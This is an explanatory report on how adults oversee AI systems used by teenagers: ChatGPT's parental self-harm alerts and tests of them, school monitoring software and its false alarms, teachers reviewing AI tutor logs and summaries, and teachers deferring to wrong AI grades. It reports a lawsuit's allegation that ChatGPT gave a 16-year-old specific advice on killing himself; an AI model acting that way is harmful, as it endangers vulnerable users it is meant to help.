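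Suppose that at 11.40 on a Saturday night a 15-year-old types "I don't want to be here on Monday." Software estimates the likelihood that the message signals danger and flags it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A reviewer at the company may then read the surrounding messages to judge whether she is dreading a chemistry test or thinking of killing herself. If the reviewer is worried, the company alerts an adult who can reach her, such as a parent, a school counsellor or, as a last resort, the police. That adult has to notice the alert, understand it and do something useful.

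An alert leads to help for a child only if flagging, review, delivery and response all work. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, the child would get help about two times in three.

### What OpenAI tells a parent

Since September 2025, OpenAI has notified parents of possible self-harm if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, software looks for prompts that suggest serious self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress, and the parent then gets a text message, an email or a push notification. OpenAI notifies parents about violence only if it bans the teenager's account. In 2026, it added notifications about eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*).

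The parent learns what kind of danger OpenAI suspects and gets links to helplines, but doesn't see the conversation. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms, and wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would rather alert a parent than stay silent. It has promised to send alerts within an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

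Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested that promise in August and September 2026 and described the results in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's, and played four teenagers in crisis, including a 13-year-old who asked how to cut herself more deeply. The conversations lasted between five minutes and an hour. All of them contained explicit disclosures, but no parent received a notification.

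Notifications did arrive on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. On the first, used before ChatGPT for Teens launched, they came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. On the second, both came within an hour, but neither gave the time of the conversation, so a parent who opened one at breakfast couldn't tell whether their child had written the message that morning or the night before.

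OpenAI disputes the results. It told Reuters that much of the testing may have ended before the controls were active, because linking accounts can take hours (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute found that some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for more than three hours and some for less.

The headline figure of two alerts in 450 prompts makes the system look worse than it was, because a parent needs one timely warning, not one for each of the 251 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious. The conversations that produced no alerts at all are stronger evidence against the system, though the reason for the missing alerts is less clear. The Institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. But the new accounts were also free, while the accounts that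 produced alerts were on paid plans. Outsiders also can't tell whether the software missed the messages or a reviewer read them and decided against an alert.

An alert delayed by three days could come too late to help. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage* quotes experts who wrote in a letter that the most acute suicidal crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours. Faster alerts are possible, at least in smaller products. When the Institute tested mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

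### What school software shows the staff

Schools, particularly in the United States, buy software that monitors pupils' school accounts and devices. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell it. Twelve reported monitoring pupils around the clock, ten reported using AI to flag activity, and only six reported having staff who review the flags. The first person to read a flagged message may therefore be a school employee with many of these products.

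Gaggle, one of the best-known companies, does employ reviewers. According to its *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, if a second reviewer finds an item concerning but not urgent, the school's emergency contacts get an email. If the item suggests an immediate threat, a reviewer phones them. The contacts may include a counsellor, a principal or the district's superintendent. If three attempts to reach them fail and a child's life seems to be at risk, the police may make a "wellness check", a visit to see whether the child is safe.

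When GoGuardian's Beacon detects signs of suicide or self-harm, it emails everyone on the school's "escalation list". The email names the pupil but leaves out what the pupil wrote or looked at. GoGuardian explains that staff must log in to see the browsing history, screenshots and the reason for the alert. Leaving these details out of the email protects the pupil's privacy if someone else sees it, but a counsellor who has forgotten their password knows only that something may be wrong with the pupil. In cases that look like active planning, GoGuardian's reviewers also phone the people on the list.

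Gaggle puts its response time for the most serious incidents at around 15 minutes. GoGuardian says its reviewers take less than three and a half minutes on average to assess an alert about active planning and start contacting the school. These are the companies' own figures, and GoGuardian's doesn't include the time it takes to reach someone. GoGuardian's alert page lists "Failed to Contact" as a possible outcome.

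School staff see much more than a parent with a linked ChatGPT account does. They may also know that the class is reading *Romeo and Juliet*, which would explain a student's sudden interest in poison.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even accurate software produces many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a district has 10,000 pupils and 50 of them are in crisis during one month. The software correctly flags 90% of the 50, or 45 pupils, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950, or 199. Staff receive 244 alerts, of which about 18% are real.

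The cause is the base rate, the share of scanned pupils who are in crisis. So few are in crisis that even a small error rate among the rest produces more alerts than the real crises do. The next table changes only the false-alarm rate. It assumes that staff spend 20 minutes on each alert, to read it, look up the pupil and ask someone who knows them.

| Share of other pupils wrongly flagged | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Staff time in the month |
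|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 45 | 82% | 18 hours |
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 47% | 32 hours |
| 2% | 199 | 45 | 18% | 81 hours |
| 5% | 498 | 45 | 8% | 181 hours |

At 2%, first checks alone take about half of one full-time job, and a pupil who really is in crisis needs far more than 20 minutes.

A district can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the software will then miss more pupils in crisis. If a higher threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and the share of crises caught to 60%, staff would get 80 alerts instead of 244, but the software would miss 20 of these pupils instead of five.

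Company reviewers can improve on this because they read the context. If they remove nine in ten of the 199 false alerts and one in ten of the real ones, the school receives about 60 alerts, two-thirds of them real. But the reviewers will also have dismissed alerts about four or five pupils in crisis without anyone at the school knowing.

Crises may be rarer than in this example. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). At that rate, 15 of 10,000 pupils would have such conversations. With the original 90% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate, only about 6% of alerts would then be real. The estimate covers users of all ages, so the rate among teenagers could be higher or lower.

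### What schools found when they counted

Monitoring companies rarely publish their false-alarm rates. The best public count comes from an Associated Press investigation, Lurye's *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025). Over ten months, the monitoring company Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including more than 200 from homework. One pupil said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

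Somewhat more than a third of the Lawrence alerts were therefore real concerns, a higher share than in the illustration. But Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* promises human review of every alert, so a person had presumably checked the false alarms and let them through. The count also includes alerts about nudity and violence, and it depends on officials' judgement, so an alert about a pupil in danger would be counted as a nonissue if they dismissed it.

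Other evidence is more limited. In *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, a sharply critical essay, Jackson (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that GoGuardian raised more false alarms than accurate ones and had flagged Bible verses containing the word "naked". Jackson also cites a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND that found scant evidence that such tools prevent youth suicide, which is the main reason schools give for buying them. O'Daffer and Bloss likewise note that there is little research on whether the software works.

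Alerts about pupils are fairly common. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10% of the district's enrolment, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four.

### How alerts harmed and helped pupils

Most of these pupils presumably face only a short, awkward conversation, but some face much worse. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old whose friends had teased her about her tan replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her from her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment",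 but Tennessee law gives staff little discretion to do so because it requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately.

Even an alert that leads to treatment can do harm. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led the authorities to hospitalize a child involuntarily in 72 cases. Some of those children may have been in grave danger, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that very many children remember these involuntary examinations as traumatic, which might make a pupil less willing to confide in anyone the next time.

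The monitoring records are also a privacy risk. Reporters who asked the Vancouver district for information about its monitoring accidentally gained access to almost 3,500 sensitive pupil documents, which anyone with the link could have read, according to The Seattle Times and The Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*.

Some alerts do appear to have helped. An official at a Tennessee school district described a phone call near midnight about a girl for whom Gaggle had found "a very detailed suicide plan". The district arranged mental health services for her. Gaggle (2021) chose to include this account in a letter to the US Senate, and nobody can know what would have happened without the call. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A counsellor in Vancouver finds even false alarms useful because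 they give her a reason to meet pupils she doesn't know.

Neither side has a comparison of similar schools with and without the software, which would settle the matter. Lawrence does not provide one, because its school district switched from Gaggle to another company's software while pupils were suing the district over the monitoring, as Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025) reports.

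### What the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths allege

The most serious reports of missed warnings come from lawsuits against chatbot companies. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in Southern California, died by suicide in spring 2025. His parents sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave him specific advice on how to kill himself, and they blame the company's "deliberate design choices", according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*. *OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen suicide lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged 377 messages in the case for self-harm.

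If that allegation is right, the software detected the risk but no adult in the family heard about it. OpenAI introduced a system for notifying parents only after the lawsuit. The boy's death, the lawsuit and the date when notifications began are established, but the parents' claim about what caused his death is an allegation. It may be impossible to establish whether a warning would have saved him.

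OpenAI faces other cases of this kind. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it reported that a court had brought a number of them together in a single California proceeding and that lawyers planned to file more. It asked the public to reserve judgment, because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is in the company's interest, but it is also true of most lawsuits. Combining the cases is a procedural step and says nothing about who is right. Character.AI has faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths too. (A later section covers who is legally responsible when oversight fails.)

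These lawsuits can't show how often warnings fail, because parents sue after a death, and the times when a teenager got help early enough don't appear in court records.

### Too many alarms, and silence

Frequent false alarms encourage under-reliance, so a counsellor who has opened four alerts about homework may leave the fifth, a real one, until later. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district* reports that the superintendent in Lawrence acknowledged that too little training had left staff unprepared and overwhelmed. There is no public evidence that anyone there ignored a pupil in danger, but staff had more than 200 homework alerts to clear, which gave them repeated practice in dismissing alerts.

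Better information makes that less likely. *AI Can Flag the Risk. Only Humans Can Safeguard the Student*, from Ativion, which sells monitoring software, recommends that an alert include the pupil's words and what came before and after them. It also recommends that schools record the outcome of each alert and use the results to adjust thresholds. Without that record, staff have only their impression of how often the software is wrong. Lawrence's officials adjusted the settings after Gaggle wrongly flagged a photography class's work as nudity.

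The opposite error is to assume that a child is safe because there has been no alert. How reassuring the absence of an alert should be depends on the share of crises the system catches. In the illustration, one pupil in 200 was in crisis. Among pupils without an alert, the figure is about one in 1,950, which is quite reassuring. If the software caught only 10% of crises, the figure would be about one in 218, and the absence of an alert would mean almost nothing. A parent who gets no alert has no way to find out which kind of system the child is using.

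The Youth AI Safety Institute warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety. GoGuardian, which makes Beacon, acknowledges in a template letter for schools that neither the school nor Beacon can detect every suicidal pupil. Monitoring also can't cover what a pupil types on a friend's phone or says aloud.

The danger is greatest when an adult already has a reason to worry. A mother who has noticed that her son no longer sleeps or sees his friends may put off asking him about it because ChatGPT hasn't sent her an alert. This is an omission error, and her own observation is much better evidence than the lack of an alert.

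### Nights and holidays

If the alert goes to a school inbox, the 15-year-old who wrote her message on Saturday night may have to wait until Monday for an adult to see it. GoGuardian lets schools send alerts to different people outside school hours. Schools can also pause notifications during holidays, which GoGuardian says they can do "without losing alert coverage". But an alert that the software records on 27 December is of little use to a pupil if nobody opens it until January.

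A duty rota helps only if the person on duty can find the child. *Considerations and best practices*, a guide for schools that use the monitoring software Linewize Monitor, explains that the company's moderators give only the pupil's user name in an emergency. The person on duty therefore needs access to home addresses and parents' details, including at night. The guide calls for 24-hour coverage, so a school that lists only one counsellor is in effect asking that person to be on call at all times.

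Some schools pay outside services to respond to these alerts. In January 2026 Gaggle launched a service that handles alerts at night, at weekends and during school breaks. It relieves tired staff, but the people who respond don't know the pupils. According to Ativion, British standards now say that high-risk alerts should reach a school's safeguarding contact within an agreed time. Schools should agree a time for nights and weekends as well as for school hours.

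If nobody at the school answers, the remaining option may be a police visit. A visit could save the life of a pupil who has taken an overdose, but it could also frighten one who had only searched for song lyrics, and officers may arrive knowing very little about the pupil. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that it might be "very reasonable" to call the authorities when a young person was seriously discussing suicide and the company couldn't reach the parents. The steps that OpenAI now sets out for parents end with the notification and a list of helplines, which leaves a gap if a parent sleeps through the notification.

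### When telling the parent is dangerous

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with fictional teenagers, including a 14-year-old whose mother had died and whose father was abusive. She told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. No notification arrived, which counted as a failure, but a notification might have been worse for a real girl in her position.

OpenAI tells parents only what they need to know to keep the teenager safe. That may not be enough to protect a girl whose father is violent, because the notification itself reveals that she has been confiding in someone. She can refuse to link her account to his or unlink it later, but OpenAI tells him if she unlinks, and without a link it alerts nobody. She also cannot add a second adult, because a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time.

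School software can handle this better. GoGuardian's reviewers phone only the staff on the school's list and never the parents, so a counsellor can decide whether to call the father, an aunt or child protection services. The counsellor may know the family's history, or at least whom to ask. But careless staff can do harm. Jackson reports that 29 to 30% of LGBTQ pupils in monitored schools said this kind of software had led to somebody being outed, meaning that others learned of the person's sexuality or gender identity without their consent. That figure may include pupils who only knew someone it had happened to. An alert about self-harm can also reveal a pupil's sexuality or gender identity if she has explained why she is unhappy, and a counsellor who phones home should leave that out.

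OpenAI already lets users aged 18 or over name a "trusted contact", whom it can notify if it sees a serious risk of suicide. A version for teenagers would let the 14-year-old choose her aunt or a school counsellor in advance, so that OpenAI's reviewers would have someone other than her father to contact. OpenAI would have to check that the person was suitable, since a girl might name an older boyfriend.

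## Teachers reviewing conversations afterwards

Monitoring software has nothing to flag when an AI tutor politely teaches a pupil something wrong. The teacher may discover the mistake in the pupil's homework, in a test weeks later, or by reading the conversation. Several classroom AI products save pupils' conversations for teachers to read and offer a dashboard that summarises the whole class's activity in counts, labels and short notes.

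### What the teacher sees and can change

SchoolAI, a classroom platform, has an assistant called Sidekick that pupils can use on their own outside lessons. According to SchoolAI's *Student Insights Dashboard*, the teacher sees a short description of each pupil's latest chat, the number of chats and alerts, and a coloured bar that tracks the tone of the conversation. The teacher can also open the full transcript. A separate screen for lessons gives the class a mastery score, lists misconceptions and labels each pupil with a status such as "Enthusiastic" or "Frustrated". The labels and the coloured bar are the software's interpretation of the conversation, and only the transcript shows what the pupil and the AI wrote.

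The teacher can dismiss an alert and decide how to follow up, but only an administrator can change the hours when Sidekick is available. SchoolAI promises schools that "Every conversation is visible to educators", but this doesn't guarantee that educators read any of them.

Teachers, like parents, can read full transcripts of their pupils' Khanmigo conversations. They have to open the class list, choose a pupil and then choose a conversation, according to Khan Academy's *How do I view my students' Khanmigo chat history?*. Checking 150 pupils this way is slow. Teachers can also ask for an AI summary of the topics a pupil discussed, such as "spider legs, multiplication" in Khan Academy's example.

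Some products let teachers do more than review conversations. In one from Agilix, a teacher who finds a chat about self-harm can stop the pupil from sending messages in it, though the pupil can still open it. On many platforms, teachers can also rewrite a chatbot's instructions, which could correct a fault for the whole class.

New instructions don't always work, though. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026), 27 middle school teachers set up chatbots for science or computing activities and tried them out for about an hour. The chatbots' replies matched the teachers' rules in 70.4% of cases and the stated purpose in 59.3%. So a teacher who adds a rule to fix a fault found in the logs has to read more logs to find out whether the rule worked.

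### How often teachers open the logs

No published study seems to have counted how often teachers review pupils' conversations, although the platforms could easily do so. Researchers at Stanford tracked every action that more than 9,000 teachers took on SchoolAI in the first months of the 2024–25 school year (Stanford SCALE's *Stanford Study Reveals AI's Growing Place In K–12 Classrooms*). According to SchoolAI, the study found that teachers spent 23% of their usage time on chatbots for pupils, which presumably includes both building the chatbots and reading what pupils wrote to them.

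In *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms*, Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed 2,891 teachers in Washington State who used the Colleague AI platform in autumn 2025. Lesson planning made up at least 60% of the activity in every district. The researchers counted teachers' sessions, minutes, conversations and messages with the AI, but not how often they opened a pupil's chat. In the four districts that supplied pupil data, about half of the teachers who used the platform used it four times or fewer in four months. Those teachers can't have been reading pupils' chats every week, though many of them may have had none to read.

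### Three months of reading other people's chats

The most detailed account of this work comes from a German university, where Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a statistics course for computer scientists. In the course, 159 students discussed weekly exercises with an AI learning assistant. The tutors, who were advanced students themselves, gave tutorials and marked exercises. Each also had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write down how the assistant should have behaved differently.

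One researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings without taking part. The researchers also gave the tutors four questionnaires and held two workshops, one after six weeks and one after twelve. In each workshop, tutors first reflected alone and then compared their experiences in groups. None of the researchers taught the course, so tutors could complain freely.

Tutors found the workload manageable and felt free to do the work in their own way, but they called reviewing conversations "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". One reached the point of not wanting to read another conversation. Over the term, they mentioned the task less and less in their meetings.

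The tutors also didn't know what to aim for, because nobody had told them how much help from the assistant was enough and how much was too much. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another.

The third complaint was that the tutors' feedback seemed to change nothing. One tutor said they "don't know whether it helps", with good reason. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students, so the researchers used it to change the assistant only once in the term, in week 9. They turned the most common criticisms into new instructions for the assistant, mainly to keep its explanations of context short and give less away in its hints.

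That was one of six changes introduced together:

| Change | What it was for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choosing chats by features such as length | Tutors liked the control and could pick more interesting chats, but the work was still repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Showing a chat to the other tutors, with a comment | One tutor said it created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Receiving comments on one's own reviews | A tutor valued the comments but wanted them sooner and more often |
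| Save for later | Setting a chat aside | Tutors had little to say about it, though one used it to collect chats to discuss with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Writing to the student about a mistake | Tutors could respond to a specific problem, but students couldn't reply |
| New instructions for the assistant | Letting tutors see their feedback take effect | Tutors wanted this to happen continuously, and still doubted that their reviews mattered |

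After these changes, seven of the eight tutors felt more competent at the task, and the eighth felt the same. But almost none felt more connected to other people, even though they praised peer sharing. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, near the end of a busy term. The researchers also can't separate the effects of the six changes, which were made at once.

Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can relieve the boredom but can't determine what the assistant should do. The teaching team or the company has to decide that. Otherwise the standard depends on which tutor opens the conversation.

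### What carries over to schools

A teacher reading 30 chats about the same worksheet will probably find it as repetitive as the tutors did. Teachers who send complaints to a company and hear nothing back will probably also see no results from their work, as happened with the tutors. If members of a mathematics department disagree about how much help an AI tutor should give, they will also send the company contradictory reports.

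A major difference is that the university students were anonymous, so the tutors could not ask a confused student about a chat, and they missed that contact. A schoolteacher usually knows who wrote the chat and can explain the mistake in person. Seeing the result of that explanation may make the reading feel more worthwhile. But knowing who wrote the chat also makes reading it more intrusive, particularly because the university students were adults who could refuse to let the researchers use their data, while a 12-year-old on a school account may have no such choice.

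The tutors also had a weekly quota, which many teachers don't. The study was about how the work felt and did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. It covered only eight people on one computer science course, so it can show which problems schools should expect but not how common they will be.

### How much of the conversation anyone reads

At the minimum quota of five conversations each, the eight tutors read 40 a week. If each of the 159 students held one conversation a week, the tutors read about a quarter of them. The share may have been lower, because students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant over the term. If each interaction was a separate conversation, tutors reading 40 a week for twelve weeks would have read 480 of them, or 19%.

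Even that is more than most schools could manage, because the course had one tutor for every 20 students. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026), a study of AI discussions in schools, lists one teacher whose 136 pupils held 260 conversations. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 13 hours. If each pupil held one conversation a week, a teacher who read five a week would cover less than 4%.

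A teacher who reads a few conversations chosen at random is more likely to find common problems than rare ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils hold 160 conversations in a week. In one, a pupil mentions being hit at home, and in another 16 the AI gives away an answer when it should have given a hint.

| | Teacher reads 40 at random | Teacher reads 10 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening the conversation about being hit | 25% | 6% |
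| Chance of opening at least one of the 16 | 99% | 66% |

Random reading is therefore a poor way to find a single child in danger, but it works well for faults that keep recurring. A teacher who read ten a week for four weeks would have about a 99% chance of opening at least one conversation with the recurring fault. (Opening it is not the same as noticing the fault.)

Reading only the chats that software has flagged has the opposite weakness. If the software recognises what the child wrote, the teacher may go straight to the child who was hit, but won't see how the AI usually teaches. Education Week (2026) reports an analysis by the monitoring company Securly that classed about 80% of pupils' interactions with AI as appropriate for school. The researcher Roschelle wondered whether those interactions had helped or hindered pupils' understanding, which the label "appropriate" doesn't measure.

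Ordinary teaching faults may be very common. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 900 conversations with 35 chatbots that university and college staff had set up, mostly for students. In 53.8% of the conversations the chatbot skipped a step that its instructions required, and in 10.1% it gave incorrect content. Few safety filters would flag a chatbot for not asking what a student already knew. The users were adults, and an AI model did most of the classifying after the researchers had checked it against their own judgements, so the exact rates may not apply to schools.

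The same researchers then wrote extra instructions aimed at the six most common faults. In a randomised test with 200 college students, the average number of these faults per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49. Reading ordinary conversations can help reduce faults if somebody acts on the results.

Pupils can help choose what the teacher reads. Morgan's *How to view student chat history* describes a badge on Mindjoy, another classroom platform, that shows the teacher which pupils have given a reply a thumbs-down. This should flag confusing or annoying replies, but it will miss a wrong answer that the pupil believed.

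If university tutors use the conversation filter they liked to pick chats that look interesting, nobody can use their findings to estimate how the assistant usually behaves. A school could sensibly read every chat the software flags, plus a few chosen at random. Working through the class list in order is a good alternative to choosing at random, because it ensures that the teacher reads something from every child. If the teacher instead read chats from a random quarter of the class each week, they would still have read nothing from about a third of pupils after four weeks.

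### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

Most chats in a random sample will be fine, and reading them is dull. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this matters in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask that same operator to check the automatic system and take over when it fails.

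The first difficulty is sustaining attention. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers often made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can copy numbers without taking them in. Similarly, if a school asks teachers to tick a box when they have reviewed the week's chats, they may tick it without taking in what the chats say.

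The second difficulty is that operators lose skill. They learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they forget what they don't use. Someone who has only watched for years is out of practice when the system fails, which is when the job is hardest. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would not have their skills. She called monitoring one of the worst kinds of job, "very boring but very responsible". The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

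The comparison with teaching is imperfect because a teacher reading logs can take a break after twenty minutes, which a plant operator can't do. But a teacher learns how 13-year-olds misunderstand brackets by helping many of them, one at a time, and seeing which explanations work. If an AI tutor takes over most of that help, an experienced teacher gets less practice and a new one may never get enough to recognise a bad explanation in a log. Teachers still spend most of their day teaching, so any loss of skill would probably be slow, and no study seems to have measured it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence from other settings that people who use AI regularly can lose skills and become less vigilant.

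Reviewers can also learn from the logs. Two of the university tutors enjoyed what they learned from the conversations, and another said the task made them reflect on how they help students. Faas and colleagues see a risk in this, because a tutor who learns from the assistant what a good explanation looks like is less able to judge the assistant independently.

### When the teacher reads only the summary

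AI summaries make reviewing faster and probably less boring, since a teacher can read thirty in a few minutes, but the teacher then relies on a second AI system to report what happened in each conversation. If the summarising model misses the error in 3(x − 4) = 3x − 4, its summary may read "Practised expanding brackets and solved a linear equation with some guidance." The teacher would then have no reason to open the transcript, and would be more confident that the lesson had gone well.

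In *AI as a Teaching Partner*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) asked teachers to check such summaries during a seven-week trial with 21 teachers and more than 600 pupils in grades 6 to 12. Some of the researchers work for Colleague AI, whose product they were testing. Teachers rated over 140 summaries on five criteria, and half needed no changes on any of them. About 90% were fully clear, but only about two-thirds were fully accurate. Most of the faults were minor, but a teacher who sees only the summaries can't tell which are accurate, because nearly all of them read well.

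The summaries also made errors about the pupils themselves. They had trouble representing pupils who were frustrated with the AI, and in the reports that combined a pupil's activity, curious pupils who spent their time testing what the AI could do tended to appear less engaged and in need of extra help. A teacher who knows the child may dismiss this, but one who met the class last week might believe it. MagicSchool, a similar platform, uses labels, which leave even less room for doubt than sentences. It sorts pupils' activity into four levels, from "highly engaged" to "distracted", according to its guide, *Student Insights*.

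People may trust summaries without seeing any evidence for them. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that showed university instructors a summary of each session, including possible risks, but not the conversation. All six instructors who tried it agreed that it was trustworthy, though none could compare a summary with its transcript. The researchers warn that the summaries may be incomplete or wrong.

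The dashboard hid the transcripts from teachers for a good reason, to protect students' privacy and keep them willing to ask questions. The eight students who tried it were comfortable sharing summaries, but one wanted "immature ideas" and wrong guesses to stay private. A school that shows teachers only summaries can still have someone check a few randomly chosen ones against their transcripts, and tell students that this happens.

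One instructor proposed opening the transcripts only of students who seem to be at risk. That would protect most students' privacy, but the instructor would rely on the summaries to learn who is at risk. If a summary wrongly described a struggling student as doing well, the instructor would not open that student's transcript.

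## Teachers checking AI grades and AI-writing detectors

An AI summary can mislead a teacher about what a pupil did, and a wrong AI grade can end up on the pupil's record. Pennsylvania's advice that AI must not be the only grader assumes that a teacher who sees a wrong grade will correct it. Schools make a similar assumption when they let teachers use AI-writing detectors. Two experiments published in the summer of 2026 gave teachers a misleading number about a pupil's work, and in both of them many teachers made judgments close to that number.

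### A wrong mark from a colleague or from an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos had 1,339 Greek schoolteachers each review one exercise in their own subject. The exercise came with five answers, a list of which were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. About half the teachers saw four correct answers, which made the 5 too harsh because the fair mark was 8, and the rest saw only one, which made it too lenient because the fair mark was 2.

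The researchers had chosen the 5 themselves, but they told a randomly selected group of teachers that it came from a colleague and told the rest that it came from an algorithmic grading system. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

The main measure was the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

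Suppose an AI tool gives a 5 to a test whose four correct answers should earn an 8, and the teacher who checks it enters 6.5. The grade is still 1.5 points too low, which is half of the AI's three-point error.

| The wrong mark of 5 was | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
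| Too lenient | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap for harsh marks 22% larger. They divided an adjusted estimate of 0.302 points by the 1.386-point gap under the human label. The adjustment accounts for differences between teachers in subject, county and personal background. Without it, the average gaps under the two labels differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. The label very probably had some effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

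The researchers detected no difference between the labels for lenient marks. The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

The mark probably influenced teachers more than its label did. When teachers believed a colleague had given the harsh 5, the average gap was still 46% of the original error. The AI label added about another 10%. This looks like anchoring, since the teachers could see that four of the five answers were correct but still stayed close to the 5.

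Anchoring may not explain all of it, because no group marked the exercise without seeing the suggested 5. Teachers also differ in how they mark. On an earlier exercise with no suggested mark, their marks had a standard deviation of more than two points, though the exercise varied by subject. Some teachers may also avoid marks near the ends of a scale, or be unwilling to cut a pupil's mark from 5 to 2, whoever proposed the 5. Even so, hiding that a mark came from an AI would probably remove only a small part of the problem. Having teachers decide on their own mark first, which the next section examines, seems more promising.

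### Why teachers might accept a harsh mark from an AI they distrust

On average, the teachers in this experiment were slightly unwilling to let AI grade (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5) and considered it slightly unethical (−1.3 on the same scale). In both the harsh and the lenient versions, they rated the AI's ability below a colleague's. Some commented that an AI can't know about circumstances such as a pupil's illness or an abusive home. One asked how to grade a child who would be "married off at 12" if held back a year.

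Yet they corrected the AI's harsh marks less than a colleague's. The researchers think this is because teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people don't give a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt.

The evidence for this is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. After marking, teachers rated the grader's ability, intentions, fairness and sense of responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. Perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The researchers estimated these shares separately, so they can add up to more than 100%.

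This part of the study is much weaker than the comparison of marks. Teachers rated the grader after they had marked the work, so a teacher who had left the 5 almost unchanged may have decided afterwards that the grader must be competent. The analysis implies that the AI label raised teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings themselves. Teachers rated the AI below a colleague even when the mark was harsh, although the gap was smaller than for lenient marks. Goulas and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Another possibility, which they didn't test, is that teachers thought a strict system must be applying some rule they hadn't seen.

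Whatever the reason, asking teachers whether they trust AI would not have shown how they would treat its marks.

### Who deferred most

The AI label had its clearest effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a master's degree or doctorate, taught humanities, or felt very confident with technology. It widened the gap by 0.44 to 0.53 points in each of these groups. The researchers found no reliable effect among teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree, taught science or mathematics, or felt less confident with technology.

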